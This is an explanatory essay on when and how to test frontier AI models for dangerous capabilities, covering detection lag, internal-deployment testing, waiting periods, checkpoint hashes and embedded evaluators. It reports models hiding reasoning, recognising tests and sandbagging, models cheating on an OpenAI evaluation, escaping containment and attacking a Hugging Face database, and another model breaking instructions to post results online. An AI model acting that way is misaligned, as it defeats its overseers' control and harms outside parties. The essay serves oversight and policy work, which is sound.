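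Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This method is also becoming less reliable, since more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Kaplan, Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. Testers can also fine-tune a model on tasks with known correct answers, which can bring out ability that ordinary prompting misses. Developers can compare test results with what their monitors find in everyday use. A large difference is a reason to reassess the model even if no test is scheduled.

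### A formal model of late detection

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) build a mathematical model of the risk that tests miss dangerous abilities. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, y, and that tests can be ordered by the level of danger they detect. An AI system's true level is y_t, and a test for any higher level detects nothing. Tests may also miss levels that the system has reached. The test sensitivity, r(y), is how well they detect a given level. The estimated danger, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

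The paper defines bias as the average estimate minus the true level:

bias = E[ŷ] − y_t

For a threshold y*, the chance that the tests detect the crossing is:

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

When a system's capability, y_t, just reaches the threshold, y*, the chance of detecting the crossing is zero. That chance rises only as the system moves further past the threshold. The lag is the amount of AI progress between the crossing and its detection.

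In this example with invented numbers, the threshold is at level 6. One developer has a sensitivity of 1 at every level. Another has a sensitivity of 1 up to level 5 but only 0.25 above it, because tests for severe dangers are harder to build.

| | Good tests at every level | Few tests above level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the crossing when the system is at level 7 | 63% | 22% |
| Chance at level 8 | 86% | 39% |
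| Average estimate at level 8 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Average lag | 1 level | 4 levels |

With few tests for severe dangers, the average estimate is still below the threshold when the system is two levels above it. If AI advances one level every six months, the average lag is two years instead of six months. If progress doubles in speed, both lags halve, but the system is just as dangerous by the time somebody notices. The formula does not include the wait for the next scheduled test, which makes the lag longer.

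Bova and colleagues use simulations to compare ways of building up tests over time. Testing fails when estimates of danger become more biased or dangers take longer to detect, and they trace both failures to uncertainty about how AI will progress and to competition between companies. These pressures can keep companies from building enough tests or from acting on sound results. When a testing programme grows step by step, the paper recommends dividing the money between tests near the current frontier, which track steady progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how long a large jump can go unnoticed. A developer that builds only the tests its current model might pass could miss a large jump for longer.

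The single scale is a strong simplification. A model can be excellent at cyberattacks and poor at biology, so a developer would need a separate calculation for each kind of danger. The formula also leaves out false alarms, and the paper doesn't model the harm a capability causes or the use of tests to predict future dangers. Measuring r is also difficult, as the paper acknowledges. A rough method would be to run the tests on older models whose abilities are now well known and count how many of those abilities the tests miss. Even that count would underestimate what the tests miss on newer models if those models recognise tests more often, because sensitivity would then fall as the danger rises.

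### Adjusting the trigger to the cause

More frequent testing helps most against abilities that appear abruptly. With quarterly tests, a jump goes unnoticed for six weeks on average and three months at most, not counting the time the test takes. Developers can also schedule tests by pretraining progress. Testing after every drop of 0.02 in log-perplexity would have required a test about every eleven months on OpenAI's old trend and about every seven weeks on the new one. The developer would still need a maximum interval for periods when perplexity doesn't change.

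A model needs retesting after each upgrade, starting with quick tests that include the new tools and ample computation. Small upgrades still have to count together towards the next comprehensive assessment, and the buffer has to cover improvements that customers make themselves.

A buffer can also cover some of the ability that testers fail to bring out. The developer can estimate how much they miss by comparing earlier models' scores on the routine tests with the best scores anyone later achieved with those models. In the earlier example, two weeks of fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40% to 60%, so the developer should lower the next model's alert threshold by at least 20 points.

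A margin based on earlier models works only if the next model's hidden ability is about as large as theirs. A model that deliberately underperforms could exceed any such margin, and running the same tests more often wouldn't help. Perplexity is useful here despite its weaknesses, because developers measure it on the raw pretrained model and it doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves in a test. If perplexity falls sharply while the dangerous-capability scores stay flat, the developer should question the tests before relying on the scores.

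## Testing before internal use, and fixed waiting periods

Under most of the rules described so far, the timing of tests depends on the public release date, but a developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that release is therefore the wrong event to plan around. Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before it has any customers.

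Someone could steal the weights and use the model without its safeguards. An employee could misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons. The model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. These risks begin at different times, so the developer needs warnings about them at different times.

| Risk | When it begins | When the developer needs a warning |
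|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | When a checkpoint is worth stealing, possibly during pretraining | Before training, from a forecast, or at an early checkpoint |
| Misuse by staff | When staff get access | Before they get it |
| Harmful action by the model | When the model first acts with tools, including in training and tests | Before those runs |
| Misuse by customers | At limited or general release | Before release |

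Theft is the hardest of these to rule out later. As METR points out, a company can withdraw access to end misuse by customers or staff, but a thief can still take a model that nobody is using. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to avoid building models they can't protect. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage". It still considers it necessary to test before release.

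### The cost of testing internal versions

Testing every internal version would slow a developer's work. Suppose a company produces a new version every two weeks and a comprehensive assessment takes four. The company would have to run two assessments at all times, and its staff would always be working with a version at least four weeks old. The results might also be a poor guide to the final product.

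How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company can't clear a release by testing an early version, but that is the right version to test if the company wants to know what an employee or a thief could do with the model this week.

The company can also save work by testing in two stages, although the quick first stage would then have to catch any dangerous version.

Joey KL, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that because recent models often recognise tests, a company may learn more by watching a model do real work, for example through internal deployment. This is a good reason to widen internal use gradually, starting with a small group under close monitoring, but not to skip the tests, which Joey KL wants to supplement rather than replace. METR's minimum allows such a group because it applies only to widespread use.

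A developer that gets a worrying result could also delay only the public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. During such a delay, staff can keep using the model to build a stronger one, while outsiders see only the older models. The delay reduces the risk of misuse by customers, but every other risk in the table remains.

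### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation on models including GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models cheated on the test, escaped from OpenAI's isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data, including the test's answers.

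The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The public never had access to the versions that did this. Tests scheduled around a release date would not have helped, even for GPT-5.6 Sol, because testing the released version doesn't cover a version without guardrails. Researchers often use versions without guardrails for capability tests.

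The attack also took place during a dangerous-capability test, so a developer has to leave time to set up secure containment and live monitoring before it runs one. In the earlier example, testing had to begin by 1 December 2027, so if the containment takes two months to build, the developer has to start on it by 1 October.

The strength of containment a test needs depends on what the model can do, which is what the test is meant to measure. A developer can partly solve this problem by assuming that a new model's capabilities are at the top of the forecast range. The developer can then start with tests that need no network access or powerful tools, and run the most dangerous tests last.

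OpenAI disclosed another incident the day before it announced its role in the attack. An unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and, according to one of its safety researchers, later brought it back with better safeguards. An employee known as Roon welcomed the decision to take down "a well loved system" at "expense to internal acceleration". The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

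In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He worries that by sometime between March and September 2027, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the companies have about a year at most to make their testing environments much more secure.

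### Waiting periods

A trigger requires a developer to start an assessment but doesn't guarantee time to finish it. A waiting period is a fixed minimum time that the developer must wait after training a model before putting it to a given use. This doesn't require a forecast, because the period starts once training has ended. The developer also gains little by rushing the tests, since it has to wait anyway.

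A fixed waiting period is useful for safety testing only if the company also has a duty to test. Otherwise, the company could let the whole period pass without testing the model.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

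Dario Amodei proposes that a law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). During the wait, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. Smaller upgrades would be exempt, and the new model could still be used for other purposes, such as safety research or looking for security flaws.

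The proposed wait is therefore narrower than what METR asked for. Staff could use a new model for other purposes on the first day, and an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. Amodei addresses internal use in separate proposals, under which companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

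Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run addresses the risk of theft more directly, because nobody can steal a model that hasn't been trained. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

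### Filing a checkpoint with an auditor

Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, so the starting date is somewhat unclear when a company keeps improving a model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) solves this with a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the checkpoint's exact weights, and the waiting period starts on the day the auditor receives it.

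Anyone who later has both the hash and the weights can check that they match. Even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so the company can't file one checkpoint and then use another in its place. Filing a hash would have avoided METR's confusion over which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection from theft, and filing a hash preserves that protection because the hash reveals nothing useful about the model.

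Staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. The period would start at 10 calendar days and could rise to 90. annawang expects that it should rise, because some problems with more capable models are hard to find quickly, such as those that involve many agents working together, memory, or long tasks (a three-week task would outlast a 10-day wait).

The developer may keep training a checkpoint during its waiting period. annawang considered blocking this too, but decided against it because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Algorithms would also improve while training was paused, so the next run could produce a larger jump.

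The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints, including those from before post-training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Because the comparison is always with a model that has completed its waiting period, a developer can't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Models below a minimum level of ability are exempt. If a developer claims that a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, the developer faces a penalty, although annawang doesn't specify its size.

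As an emergency exception, the auditor can allow early use of a newly trained checkpoint that could counter a model already causing damage. The permission covers only that incident, and a standards body or legislature then confirms or revokes it.

The wait alone wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because annawang allows safety testing during the wait. Preventing an attack like that depends on how the developer contains and monitors the tests.

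The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. It says companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and also delay the point at which the AI systems doing the research could sabotage it or shape the next model to share their goals.

The table applies the four proposals to a model that finishes training on 1 March 2027, assuming its developer files the hash the same day.

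| Proposal | What the model may not do during the wait | First day it may |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 days | Improve the capabilities of future models | 15 March |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | Improve the capabilities of future frontier models | 30 April to 30 May |
| annawang, 10 days at first, possibly 90 later | Any internal work except safety testing | 11 March, later 30 May |
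| AI Futures Project, nine months | AI research | 1 December |

annawang's first version has the shortest wait but blocks the most. For misuse by staff, ten days without general access offer more protection than nine months in which everyone outside AI research can use the model.

### How much a wait slows AI progress

Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He wants to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can keep up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how well this would work, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37.

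The delay is limited because research continues during the wait with the best model that staff are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, a new model has about 9% more of it than a model 14 days older, 1.5 times as much as one 60 days older, and 5.6 times as much as one nine months older.

In the following invented example, building each new model would take 16 months of research at ordinary human speed. Each model doubles the speed of research, and staff have to wait two months before using it.

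| Model under construction | Research speed without a wait | Months without a wait | Months with a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1× | 16 | 16 |
| Second | 2× | 8 | 9 |
| Third | 4× | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 8× | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 30 | 33 |

Staff wait three times, for six months altogether, but lose only three months, because they carry on at half speed with the previous model. In general, each wait costs:

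delay = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait delays research by about five and a half days. However much better the new model is, the wait can't delay research by more than 60 days. The total delay can exceed 60 days because every generation has to wait, but it is finite if the number of generations is finite.

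Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar results from the project's modelling. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, the wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, so the real delay could be shorter.

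The similar figures from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock aren't independent evidence, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. If that modelling is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both estimates are wrong too. METR's finding that development at Anthropic is going roughly twice as fast supports the idea that AI speeds up development, but it doesn't show how quickly the effect will grow.

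Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so most of the work the next model depends on still gets done.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and prefers limits on how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

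### Whether the wait is long enough to test

A waiting period can give testers the time they need even if it doesn't slow AI progress much. The 126-day result is about when superintelligence arrives, so it doesn't show whether 60 days is long enough to find out if a model is dangerous.

Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, which is half the 20 that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations but more than the four days SecureBio had with Astra. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 seems to have had the longest documented period of access among recent models. METR got access to it four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks.

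Sixty calendar days contain about 42 business days, which is enough for 20 business days of capability tests and then 20 of safeguard tests, if the safeguards already exist. A 90-day wait would leave about five more weeks to build or repair them. Building safeguards took three months in the earlier example, so even 90 days would be too short after a bad result. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait would allow for testing, building and retesting with about four months to spare, but it would apply only to using the model for AI research.

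A fixed period therefore works best as a minimum. Most models would pass the tests in that time, and a bad result would extend the wait until the safeguards were ready. Amodei's proposals could allow this, since the agency could lengthen the wait and the government could block internal deployment. No outside body has similar power over Anthropic's own 14-day period, so the company would have to decide for itself to keep waiting.

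If testers prepare before the wait begins, ten business days may be enough to repeat the important tests on the final version. The wait would then protect time for the last stage of a longer schedule, the stage companies have tended to cut short.

### Checking that a company has waited

Outsiders can't see when a company finished training a model or when its staff began using it. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk go to a state office, which doesn't publish them. One legal commentator quoted in Transformer thinks even the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident under the state laws.

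annawang's hash solves part of the problem. A company gains nothing by filing late, because the wait then ends later, and it can't file early because the weights don't exist yet. But the auditor still can't tell whether staff are secretly using a checkpoint that the company never filed.

Auditors might be able to use a prototype called FlashProve to check whether a company observed a waiting period. It produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An auditor could pick replies at random from the company's internal records and ask for proof that they came from a model that had completed its wait. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for a reply from any other model.

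Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as generating it normally, so a company couldn't prove every reply. Checking one in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing needed. Anthropic's team tested the prototype on a downloadable model, Llama 4 Maverick, and doesn't promise that the running code matches the formally proven protocol in every detail. Staff could also keep the forbidden replies out of the records, so someone would still have to check that the records were complete.

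Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had such access to new Claude models since mid-October.

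OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the arrangement in detail. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that models haven't tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Apollo will get selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to researchers.

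An evaluator would need records like those to check a waiting period. But the access depends on what each assessment requires, and thezvi concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before publishing, though it can say when OpenAI has refused.

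thezvi makes a similar complaint about the companies in general. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, which makes full access expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator who needs only the dates on which each model finished training and first did capabilities work would see few of those secrets, so companies have less excuse for refusing that request.

### Deciding what counts as safety work

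Anthropic's waiting period applies only to work on capabilities, and the company decides which work counts. Some cases are clear, such as asking a new model to design a better training algorithm. But if an engineer uses the model to speed up the software that runs experiments, the safety and capabilities teams both benefit. Even research on catching models that cheat can make the next model more useful, because customers want a model that does what they asked.

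annawang's rule leaves less room for this because only safety testing is exempt, but it also prevents a company from using its best model for other safety research during the wait. That is a real loss if AI systems become good at finding ways to control other AI systems. With a short wait the loss is small, since staff can use the previous model for a couple of weeks. With a nine-month wait, a broader exemption for safety research would be more valuable, and so would somebody outside the company who reviews it.

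An embedded evaluator could do this by going through a list of exempt projects and checking what each one produced. If the results of a safety project went into the next training run and improved the model's benchmark scores, the company would have to justify the exemption. This wouldn't settle every case, but it would make it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

### If competitors don't wait

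A company that waits alone gives its competitors an advantage. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* presents the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The modelling suggests that a 14-day wait causes only a modest setback, of less than 14 days of progress for each model. But a company only a few months ahead may still find it hard to accept the cumulative loss from a longer wait.

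Competitors have sometimes followed Anthropic's example. Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, and OpenAI signed its agreements within about two months, although with weaker access. Amodei hopes competitors will copy the waiting period too. A law would apply to every American developer at once, as would a compulsory common limit based on perplexity. Punto Informatico says such a law is more likely with the newly elected Democratic majority in Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

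An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states could get ahead, but he thinks it's possible to slow down and stay in front. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than either with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

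The disagreement about China mainly concerns waits long enough to change who leads. A two-week wait for testing is easier to defend, even if no other company adopts one, because the company learns whether its model is safe to use before giving it to thousands of employees.
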